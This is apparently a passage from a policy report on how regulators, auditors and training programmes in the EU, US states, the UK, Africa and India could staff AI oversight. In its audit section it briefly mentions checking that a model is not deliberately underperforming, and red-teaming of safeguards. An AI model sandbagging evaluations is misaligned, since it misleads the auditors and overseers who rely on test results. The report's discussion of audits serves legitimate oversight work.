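Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that signed an open letter calling for firm enforcement, thinks the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. There is a good case for this, because the Act leaves most of the work to developers, who must run the tests and write the reports, and a regulator can reuse what it learns about one model when it examines the next.

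Large fines also allow a small team to influence companies that it seldom inspects. If the Office evaluated three of 30 new models a year and had an even chance of finding a fault in each, a company that hid a fault would have a one in 20 chance of being caught. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, so its expected fine for hiding the fault would be up to €30 million, far more than many safety tests cost.

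This argument has three weaknesses. Fines deter companies only from breaches they know about, and some developers did not know what their agents had done. Concentrating on a few firms means choosing among risks. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned the Commission against devoting all its enforcement effort to cybersecurity and loss of control, according to Dagens PS. A team that mostly reads reports has to trust the figures in them. The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders in November to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their evaluation results and computing power use (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

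The Office's present team is probably big enough to read and question the reports of ten developers, but not to repeat their tests. How much this matters depends on how accurate the reports are, which the Office could check by testing a few randomly chosen models itself each year. If its results matched the developers', a small expert team would be enough for most models. If they often differed, the case for 100 people in the safety unit would be much stronger. Even testing a few models would require perhaps a dozen experienced evaluators, a large computing budget and access to the models.

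## Can private auditors make up for small regulators?

A regulator that cannot hire enough evaluators can make AI developers pay third-party auditors, which are independent organisations that check developers' claims and safeguards. When a law makes these checks compulsory, much of the demand for skilled people moves from the state to private audit firms. These firms set their own salaries and charge the developers, so the state needs neither a large budget nor an exemption from civil service pay scales. At first, though, the number of people who can do the work stays the same.

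### What Illinois requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York had already passed laws that make large developers publish how they manage risks. New York's legislators had also considered annual audits, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), but the state's final law does not include them.

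The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and statements about risk.

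The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The report also names the audit staff and lists their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result.

An audit firm qualifies if it can show competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore enter the market by hiring a few specialists as contractors. This helps the number of audit firms grow quickly, but it doesn't increase the number of specialists.

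The number of specialists the firms need depends on how they read the act. A developer could pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it, and lawyers and accountants could check that without specialists. But the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. To check those statements properly, an auditor has to judge whether the developer's tests support them, which requires people who have designed such tests.

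The penalties are too small to push developers towards thorough audits. If a thorough audit took ten specialists six months, at $250,000 a year each, their salaries alone would cost $1.25 million. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer is unlikely to skip the audit openly, but it can legally save money by choosing a firm that does less.

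If ten developers each bought the thorough audit, the work would occupy 50 specialists full time, half the number of technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. Demand could then grow quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the act's computing threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The number of audits depends on the number of companies, but each audit would have to cover more models. Some demand may come before 2028, because Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit first.

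### What an auditor of a frontier developer must be able to do

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of auditors' work. It recommends that they cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It also recommends auditing whole companies, because a model can cause harm inside a company without ever being released.

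Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop a model from helping anyone grow a dangerous pathogen. An evaluator has to test a version without the safeguards to find out what the model could do if they failed. A biologist judges whether the model's answers would be useful in a laboratory, and a security specialist tries to get round the safeguards. Someone else reads meeting notes and interviews staff to learn whether managers released the model despite a warning. The team must also check that the model is not deliberately underperforming, and that the version it tested is the one customers use.

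Few organisations employ all these people. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose mixed teams, in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit and subcontracts the specialist parts. For example, a large professional services firm could supply project management and auditing experience, while a small AI evaluation organisation tests the models. Each organisation may assume that another has checked something, so the lead auditor has to see all the findings, including those of any separate security audit.

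For the longer term, they propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialist endorsements in subjects such as capability evaluation or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still learn on real audits by doing limited jobs such as technical analysis.

Brundage and colleagues see universities as a promising source of staff. They suggest extra training for professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, many of whom already have much of the technical skill and would welcome the income. A publicly funded doctoral student could then contribute to oversight years before graduating, but would still need to learn to design evaluations, which the public programmes barely teach.

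More staff would not make every kind of audit possible. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and recommend that the leading developers aim for the second level in the near term.

### Keeping auditors independent

The people best able to audit an AI company have often worked for one, and many still own shares in one. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. If a long waiting period for former employees would exclude too many people, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

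Audit firms also need enough clients that they can afford to lose one. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. To stay below 15%, a firm whose clients all pay the same fees needs at least seven. If there are ten frontier developers and each hires one auditor, only one firm can have seven of them.

A second firm could stay under the limit only by earning most of its income elsewhere. The rule therefore favours big accounting and consulting firms over small evaluation organisations, which makes it harder to build the large, varied pool of auditors that Brundage and colleagues want. They acknowledge this and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

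The paper also calls for research into ways of paying auditors that do not make them dependent on the companies they audit, because letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. SB 315 lets developers choose their auditors. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that could win audit contracts, such as METR and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, although their proposals would also restrict auditors.

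### California's register

California instead regulates the auditors without requiring any new audits, under a law that took its final form in September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state must set up an online register by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

To register, a firm provides its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certificates it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedures, but it does not take a test. The people on each audit must collectively have the necessary skills, and the firm decides whether they do. The register will carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone listed. The public can report misconduct, which can lead to a firm's removal.

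An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An evaluator could therefore join the company as soon as the audit ends, which makes it easier for audit firms to recruit but weakens the audits.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long experience of staying independent from clients, but an accountancy licence is not evidence that they can test an AI model.

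### Building a profession in the UK

The British government is trying to build an auditing profession without a law like Illinois's. It uses the broader term "AI assurance" for checking that AI systems are trustworthy and work as intended. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the sector employs 12,500 people. McAleese counted about 1,100 people in AI safety and governance worldwide, so most assurance staff must do other work, such as checking ordinary business software for bias.

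Even firms in this larger sector report trouble finding staff with the full range of skills. Research for the roadmap found that firms train auditors themselves because outside courses cost too much and have little practical use. It also found that newcomers have no clear route into the work. One practitioner quoted in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* said that "there's no university course for this."

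In June 2026 DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional body for British IT workers, leads it. The members include the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what they should produce in the first year:

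- a framework of the skills that assurance work requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering practitioners
- an account of the information that auditors need from companies
- recommendations on data standards and on making British qualifications work abroad
- recommendations on how the profession should grow

The skills framework matters most for public training, because DSIT plans to use it to decide whether to fund more courses. On the consortium's timetable, that decision is unlikely before mid-2027. Market forecasts differ too much to be of much help in deciding how many people to train. The government thinks the market could grow more than 18-fold by 2035, while the trade association techUK expects it to grow six-fold over a decade.

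None of the consortium's founding members is an AI developer, but techUK runs an advisory group for companies that build, buy and use AI. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says its role is to make sure industry has a voice throughout. Auditors' future clients will therefore help shape the profession's standards. The AI Security Institute, where most of the government's experienced evaluators work, is not a founding member either, although the consortium also has observers. Without their advice, the framework could easily describe governance work well and model testing badly.

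### What the existing certificates prove

Several credentials already exist, and California's register will add another by 2029. They certify very different things.

| Credential | Holder | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP's AI governance certificate | A person | They passed an exam on AI governance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation | It has a management system for AI that meets the standard |
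| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | A body that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | It is competent to audit those systems |
| BSI's language model assessment | A finished application | How well it performed in tests |
| Registration in California (planned) | An audit business | It gave the state its details and procedures |

The IAPP, which began as an association for privacy professionals, sets a multiple-choice exam on the basics of AI, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how organisations should manage its development and use. Someone can pass without ever having run an evaluation. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard, adds AI requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The requirements include making sure that auditors understand AI systems and their risks. However, the auditors examine how a company manages AI, and the standard does not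 require them to test what a model can do.

BSI's assessment comes closer to testing. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, it measures, among other things, whether a chatbot's answers are correct, relevant and free of toxic language. These results are useful to a company buying a chatbot, but they would not show whether the underlying model could break into a network.

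Certification still has advantages. Most buyers and most readers of published audits cannot judge an auditor's work, so a reliable certificate would save them from guessing. It would also give colleges something to teach towards, and an auditor who could lose it would have a reason to be careful. In a BCS survey reported in the Engineering Council's *Industry news*, 75% said they would trust an IT professional more if that person were on a public register. BCS already registers IT professionals and would benefit from a larger register.

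The main danger is that an exam tests whatever is easiest to examine. A multiple-choice paper can assess knowledge of the law, but not the ability to judge whether a negative test result means that a model is harmless. If a government made the resulting certificate compulsory, it could admit people who have never tested a model and shut out good evaluators who saw no reason to sit the exam. Existing firms may welcome such barriers. BABL AI, an audit company, testified in favour of an earlier version of California's bill, though registration in California looks too easy to keep many rivals out.

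A certificate for frontier auditors could instead depend on practical tests, like those the AI Security Institute sets its technical applicants. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and an examiner could do this with candidates by having them all assess the same model. This would cost far more than a multiple-choice exam, and experienced evaluators would have to mark it. Until such an exam exists, giving unaccredited people limited roles seems the better way to protect quality without reducing the supply of auditors.

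### Who checks the auditors

Auditors and oversight bodies want many of the same people, and auditors can often pay more. METR's base salaries for senior technical staff start above the AI Security Institute's maximum. Some of the institute's specialists, who would be well suited to audit work, reach the end of their terms in spring 2027, just as developers begin preparing for Illinois's audits. In the short run, an audit law can therefore take staff from the bodies it is supposed to help.

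Illinois will still need some of these people itself. Its emergency management agency and attorney general receive a redacted copy of each audit and review reports of serious incidents. The agency also gets regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. It can charge large developers for the cost of this work, so a lack of money need not stop it from hiring. But its staff have to be able to spot a weak audit. An auditor might conclude that a model's safeguards work after trying harmful requests only in English. Someone who had evaluated models would probably ask about other languages, while someone trained only in compliance might accept the conclusion.

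Financial auditing shows what can happen without such checks. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It would pay more than the civil service to compete for staff, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. It could test an auditor's work by asking a different auditor with the same access to repeat the audit.

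Repeating a sample of audits takes far fewer people than doing them all. If ten thorough audits a year need 50 specialists, repeating one of them needs five. The EU's AI Office, which can demand access to models, could have its evaluators do this. Illinois could probably afford five evaluators from its fees, but the act gives the auditor, not the state, the right to see a developer's unredacted safety documents. The state's evaluators could question an audit, but they would need the developer's cooperation or a change in the law to repeat it.

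## What can training do in countries with few AI specialists?

Illinois can hire evaluators from US companies and universities. Most countries have no frontier AI developer and few senior AI researchers, so their governments cannot recruit established experts as the UK's AI Security Institute did.

Emigration limits what training can do in these countries. A graduate in Accra who learns to evaluate frontier models will find that nearly all the jobs are abroad, at employers that pay more and have better equipment. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. The estimate is global, so the rate for any one country could be much higher or lower.

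Emigration also removes the people who would have taught the next group of specialists. If a country has two researchers who can supervise doctorates in AI safety, and each can take two new students a year, it can admit only four a year, however many scholarships its government funds.

Oversight work is also different in these countries, because officials mostly oversee systems built by foreign companies and have no access to the developers' records, staff or computers. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, add that a government with plenty of public computing power can support independent testing directly, while one that depends on imported hardware and foreign cloud providers is more constrained. A health ministry that buys an American chatbot may never learn how the company trained it, but it can find out whether the chatbot gives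 safe advice to patients who write in Hausa. That takes nurses and Hausa speakers who know how to design a fair test, and a country can train them faster than it can train researchers.

### How many African states work on AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reviews national AI strategies and the African Union's continental strategy. It reports that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability.

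The percentage comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers looked for evidence on 19 topics in 138 countries between November 2021 and November 2023. On safety, they looked for government frameworks, government actions and work by organisations outside government. An African country counted as active if there was evidence of any one of these. Of the 41 African countries, 11 had at least one, and only Kenya had all three.

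This was a low bar, since a state could pass without employing anyone able to test a model. Kenya's framework, for example, is a passage in its digital masterplan that calls for a future AI plan to make systems safe and secure. The 26.8% figure therefore shows how many states had paid attention to the subject but is weak evidence of their capacity. The data also predate the African Union's strategy of July 2024 and South Africa's draft policy framework. By July 2025, 13 African countries had a national AI strategy or draft policy, according to Okolo and Raji. More governments have probably taken up the subject since the data were collected, but adopting a strategy does not create staff posts.

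### The case for an African institute

Segun and colleagues want an AI safety institute for Africa, which had none when they wrote. Kenya had joined the international network of such institutes without having one of its own. The institute would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and help regulators respond to them. It would also try to secure advanced computing power, because Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and researchers there struggle to run large automated evaluations of frontier models.

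The strongest argument for the institute is the need to test AI systems in African languages. Segun and colleagues propose tests in more than 25 of them and a system that would warn of deepfakes and incitement in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo, which companies monitor poorly. During Ethiopia's Tigray war, Meta's moderation systems failed to flag some hate speech and violent content. An evaluator who does not speak Oromo cannot judge whether an Oromo sentence is a threat, whatever their technical skills. Journalists, translators and teachers who speak the language could learn to write and mark test questions within weeks, so this is one of the few kinds of evaluation for which a short course would produce useful staff.

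The proposal by Segun and colleagues defines AI safety to include job losses, electronic waste, military drones and foreign control of data centres, and a new institute that took on all of these would handle most of them badly. Segun and Adams work at the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, which publishes the index and could benefit from more funding for this work.

### India's fellowships and laboratories

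India has far more technical talent than most countries without a frontier developer. It accounted for 19.9% of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, second in the world, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025). India also builds its own models but still mainly uses models from elsewhere, according to Shinde (2026) in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*.

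The government's IndiaAI Mission, launched in March 2024, has ₹103.7 billion to spend over five years. Its training programme, FutureSkills, gets ₹8.8 billion. The programme for safe and trusted AI gets ₹205 million, less than £2 million, or about one rupee for every 43 that go to training. These budgets come from a policy update by Sachdeva for the Indian think tank IMPRI, which also compares the programme's targets with its results:

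| Part of FutureSkills | Target | Reached by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral fellowships | 500 | 228 |
| Master's fellowships | 5,000 | 145 |
| Undergraduate fellowships | 8,000 | 288 |
| Data and AI laboratories in smaller cities | 27 | 31 |

The IndiaAI Mission had awarded just over 200 fellowships by July 2025, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI approves 27 data labs in tier 2 and 3 cities*. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* reproduces a later official total of 686 fellowships at 178 institutions. Even if the mission adds 500 a year, it will have made about 2,000 awards by March 2029, or 15% of its target.

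The undergraduate and master's fellowships are also modest top-ups to existing scholarships. They last for the length of a student's project, which is one year for undergraduates and two for master's students (Outlook Business' *MeitY Invites Nominations for AI Fellowships from Premier Institutes Under IndiaAI Mission*). The doctoral fellowships come closest to a specialist programme, and they are also the nearest to meeting their target.

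The 686 fellows are spread over 178 institutions, an average of fewer than four each. This spread helps students outside the elite universities, but a lone student has no group to learn from and may have no supervisor who has evaluated a frontier model. Sachdeva writes that only the 50 top-ranked institutions are eligible and wants to open the scheme further. Since 178 institutions already have fellows, the government must have relaxed that rule or applied it to several rankings.

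The laboratories instead teach data annotation (labelling the examples that AI systems learn from) and data curation (selecting and cleaning those examples). Of the 5,544 people who registered, 3,161 completed the training and 1,249 (23%) earned a certificate. The government allows ₹6.9 million over three years for each of the first 27 laboratories, and has approved another 543 in technical colleges. At that rate, the additional laboratories would cost about ₹3.7 billion, 18 times the whole budget for safe and trusted AI.

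Annotation is useful preparation for one part of oversight, because someone has to label a chatbot's answers as safe or harmful before anyone can score the chatbot. However, the courses train people to annotate for companies and do not teach them how to design tests. The closest public training to an evaluator's work may be a certificate for AI security professionals that India's computer emergency response team launched with the company SISA in September 2024.

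### India's safety institute

India's technology ministry announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. NeGD (2025), a government digital agency, describes its structure as a "hub and spoke model". A small central office commissions work from universities, companies and other partners. Each partner sets up its own institute cell to do its share, according to a copy of the official call reposted on fundsforNGOs.

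This arrangement suits a country where experts already have jobs. A professor can evaluate models without resigning or accepting a civil service salary, and doctoral students in the cell learn from real tests. The central office still needs people who can judge its partners' work.

Hiring for that office has been slow. The ministry advertised for a director in May 2026, 16 months after the announcement. The director will recruit the institute's researchers, engineers and policy specialists, according to Digital India Corporation's *Director*. Applications for a general manager, a single contract post whose duties include supporting the institute's "establishment and build-out", closed on 21 September (Digital India Corporation's *General Manager*). Shinde and the mission's website, IndiaAI, both describe the institute as established, but on 7 October the mission's chief operating officer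 still spoke of its formal constitution as a future event (Ayush 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). The institute evidently has a policy and a set of partnerships but hardly any staff.

The IndiaAI Mission has already chosen 13 research projects on subjects such as bias, algorithm auditing and deepfakes. One group of five includes tools for attacking language models to find their weaknesses and a study of gender bias in models that advise farmers (ETV Bharat). If the mission's whole safety budget were split evenly among the 13 projects, each would get about ₹16 million.

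According to the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, no Indian body works solely on testing the models that companies release to Indian users. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, told Ayush that India had not produced any AI safety benchmarks.

Demand for such testing is growing inside government. In 2026, 62 ministries and departments listed 762 problems they hoped AI could help solve. If each problem led to one system that took one person-month to check, the checks would occupy 64 people for a year. India has plenty of software testers who could learn to do this, but no employer has created the posts, so more fellowships will not fill the gap until the institute or the ministries start hiring.

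### Nigeria's three million

Nigeria's 3 Million Technical Talent programme (3MTT) aims to train more people than India's fellowships, at a more basic level. The communications ministry launched it in October 2023 to train three million people in technical skills by 2027. Its first cohort had 30,000 places, 1% of the target, and the ministry planned 270,000 more for the next stage. Trainees spend a few months taking online courses and attending sessions at local training centres.

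Completion rates elsewhere vary widely, so the target is a poor guide to how many people will finish. If three million Nigerians registered and 23% earned a certificate, as in India's laboratories, about 680,000 people would qualify. At the rate in Ghana's coding programme, one completion for every 24 accounts, 125,000 would.

The programme's dozen or so subjects include software development, data science, machine learning, cybersecurity and animation. None covers evaluating or regulating AI models, but trainees in software testing and cybersecurity already learn relevant skills. Software testers learn to look for cases where a program fails. An extra month on language models, with exercises in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, could prepare the best of them to run simple evaluations. Choosing one in 100 trainees from the first cohort would give Nigeria 300 candidates.

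Nigeria currently has few public posts for people trained through 3MTT. Four consolidated AI bills passed a second reading in its House of Representatives in December 2024. Okolo and Raji found that one of them, which would require risk assessments and impose penalties, did not sort AI systems by level of risk and lacked the technical detail needed to apply its principles. An inspector could not tell from the bill which systems to examine first or what a developer had to prove. Until Nigeria has a law that creates inspection work and a body to carry it out, 3MTT can supply companies with junior staff but cannot do much for oversight.

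The ministry also wants Nigeria to become a net exporter of technical talent, so a graduate who takes a job with a foreign company counts as a success. Exporting talent is a reasonable goal for a country with many young people looking for work, but it is different from keeping evaluators in the country.

### Courses from outside, and what has to surround them

Governments with no AI teachers of their own can bring in outside ones. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit organisation, teaches civil servants in Asian countries the basics they need to write policies that suit their conditions. The Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries, has an AI consortium, led by Rwanda, that runs an academy and online courses. Through shared programmes like these, a few good teachers can serve many small states, and officials from neighbouring countries meet.

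A short course might teach an official to ask a vendor for test results in local languages without preparing them to judge whether the tests were any good. If nobody else in the ministry can judge them either, the official needs an outside expert to call.

Okolo and Raji make this argument about whole countries. They think governments should go beyond training courses and pay for AI policy research centres at local universities, fellowships for officials and students who want careers in AI governance, and independent think tanks. Their main example, the Global Center on AI Governance, opened in 2024. It supports their case, since the 26.8% figure exists only because researchers there collected the evidence. But one successful centre is weak evidence that centres make courses work, and Okolo and Raji do not compare countries that have both with countries that have only courses.

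A research centre also needs the same scarce senior people as a doctoral programme. If a country has only five and the centre hires three, two are left for the regulator and the universities.

### What emigration brings back

Economists have found cases where the chance to emigrate increased the number of skilled people at home. Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides studied nurses in the Philippines, using changes in American visa policy. When the United States wanted more foreign nurses, more Filipino students enrolled in nursing courses, and colleges expanded to take them. For each nurse who left, about nine additional nurses gained a licence. However, the pass rate in the licensing exam fell, so some of the growth came with lower quality.

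Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales found a similar effect in computing. During the internet boom, Indians studied computer science in the hope of working in America. Visa limits kept many of them at home, where they helped build India's software industry.

These gains depend on whether training can expand. If a share *p* of specialists emigrates, the number trained must rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − *p*) for the country to keep as many as it would without emigration. If 42% leave, a country that used to train 100 people would have to train 172. Nursing colleges could expand that much, but an AI safety programme with two supervisors could not, so the country would lose 42 people.

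Emigrants can still be useful from abroad. Ajay Agrawal, Devesh Kapur and colleagues traced citations in Indian patents and found that the emigration of inventors reduced access to knowledge at home on average, but that contacts abroad were especially valuable for India's most important inventions. In Africa, according to Segun and colleagues, experts in the diaspora, universities and civil society groups do much of the research and policy work on AI safety. Raji, who helped write the critique of Nigeria's bill, is a Nigerian lawyer studying for a doctorate in Illinois. Emigrants could also mentor students at home by video call, though the students may then follow their mentors abroad.

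### Training at home or testing together

A small country with money for only one approach could train its own evaluators, knowing that many will leave, or share a testing body with its neighbours. Suppose it trains ten evaluators a year, of whom six emigrate and one joins a public body and stays for three years. Once the programme is established, the government would have three of these evaluators at a time, too few to test a frontier model across several kinds of risk.

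Sharing reduces the number of evaluators needed, because neighbouring countries mostly import the same models:

work if each country tests alone = countries × models × full test

work with a shared body = models × full test + countries × models × local check

If ten countries use the same five models and a full test of one model takes eight person-months, the countries need 400 person-months a year to test separately, or about 33 people. A shared body needs 40 person-months for the full tests. If each country then spends one person-month per model on its own languages and uses, that adds 50. The total is 90 person-months, or between seven and eight people. Together, the ten countries' training programmes would already keep 30 people in government.

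On these numbers, a shared body is clearly better for testing frontier models, but the calculation leaves out politics. A shared body can report that a model is unsafe without having any power to keep it off the market, so each country still needs officials who can act on the report. Its member governments may also use the AI systems it ought to examine. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Uganda, where police credited the cameras with more than 836 arrests. A body that depends on governments for money may prefer to test foreign chatbots rather than systems like these.

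Setting up a regional body would probably be slow. India, with only one government involved, took 16 months to advertise for a director, and the African Union has 55 member states. Specialists would also move from poorer member countries to the host city, though they would still be working for the region.

Limited access to models matters less for an importing country, which mainly needs to know about the version its hospitals and schools can buy. The American block on foreign testing bodies stopped even the UK's institute, and an African one would have less influence with developers, but a shared body can still test that version once it is released. It can also download openly published models and test them without anyone's permission, if it has the computing power.

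A shared body could also provide supervisors for doctoral students and give emigrants a job worth returning for, perhaps for a year or two at first. Individual countries could then spend their own training money on procurement officials, inspectors and people who test AI systems in local languages. These staff are less likely to leave because their knowledge is worth most at home.

A few governments could try a small joint project before anyone founds an institute. Five countries might each second two people to an existing university centre for six months to test one widely used chatbot in five languages. The project would take 60 person-months and would show whether the countries can agree on what counts as a failure and whether the ten people return home afterwards.
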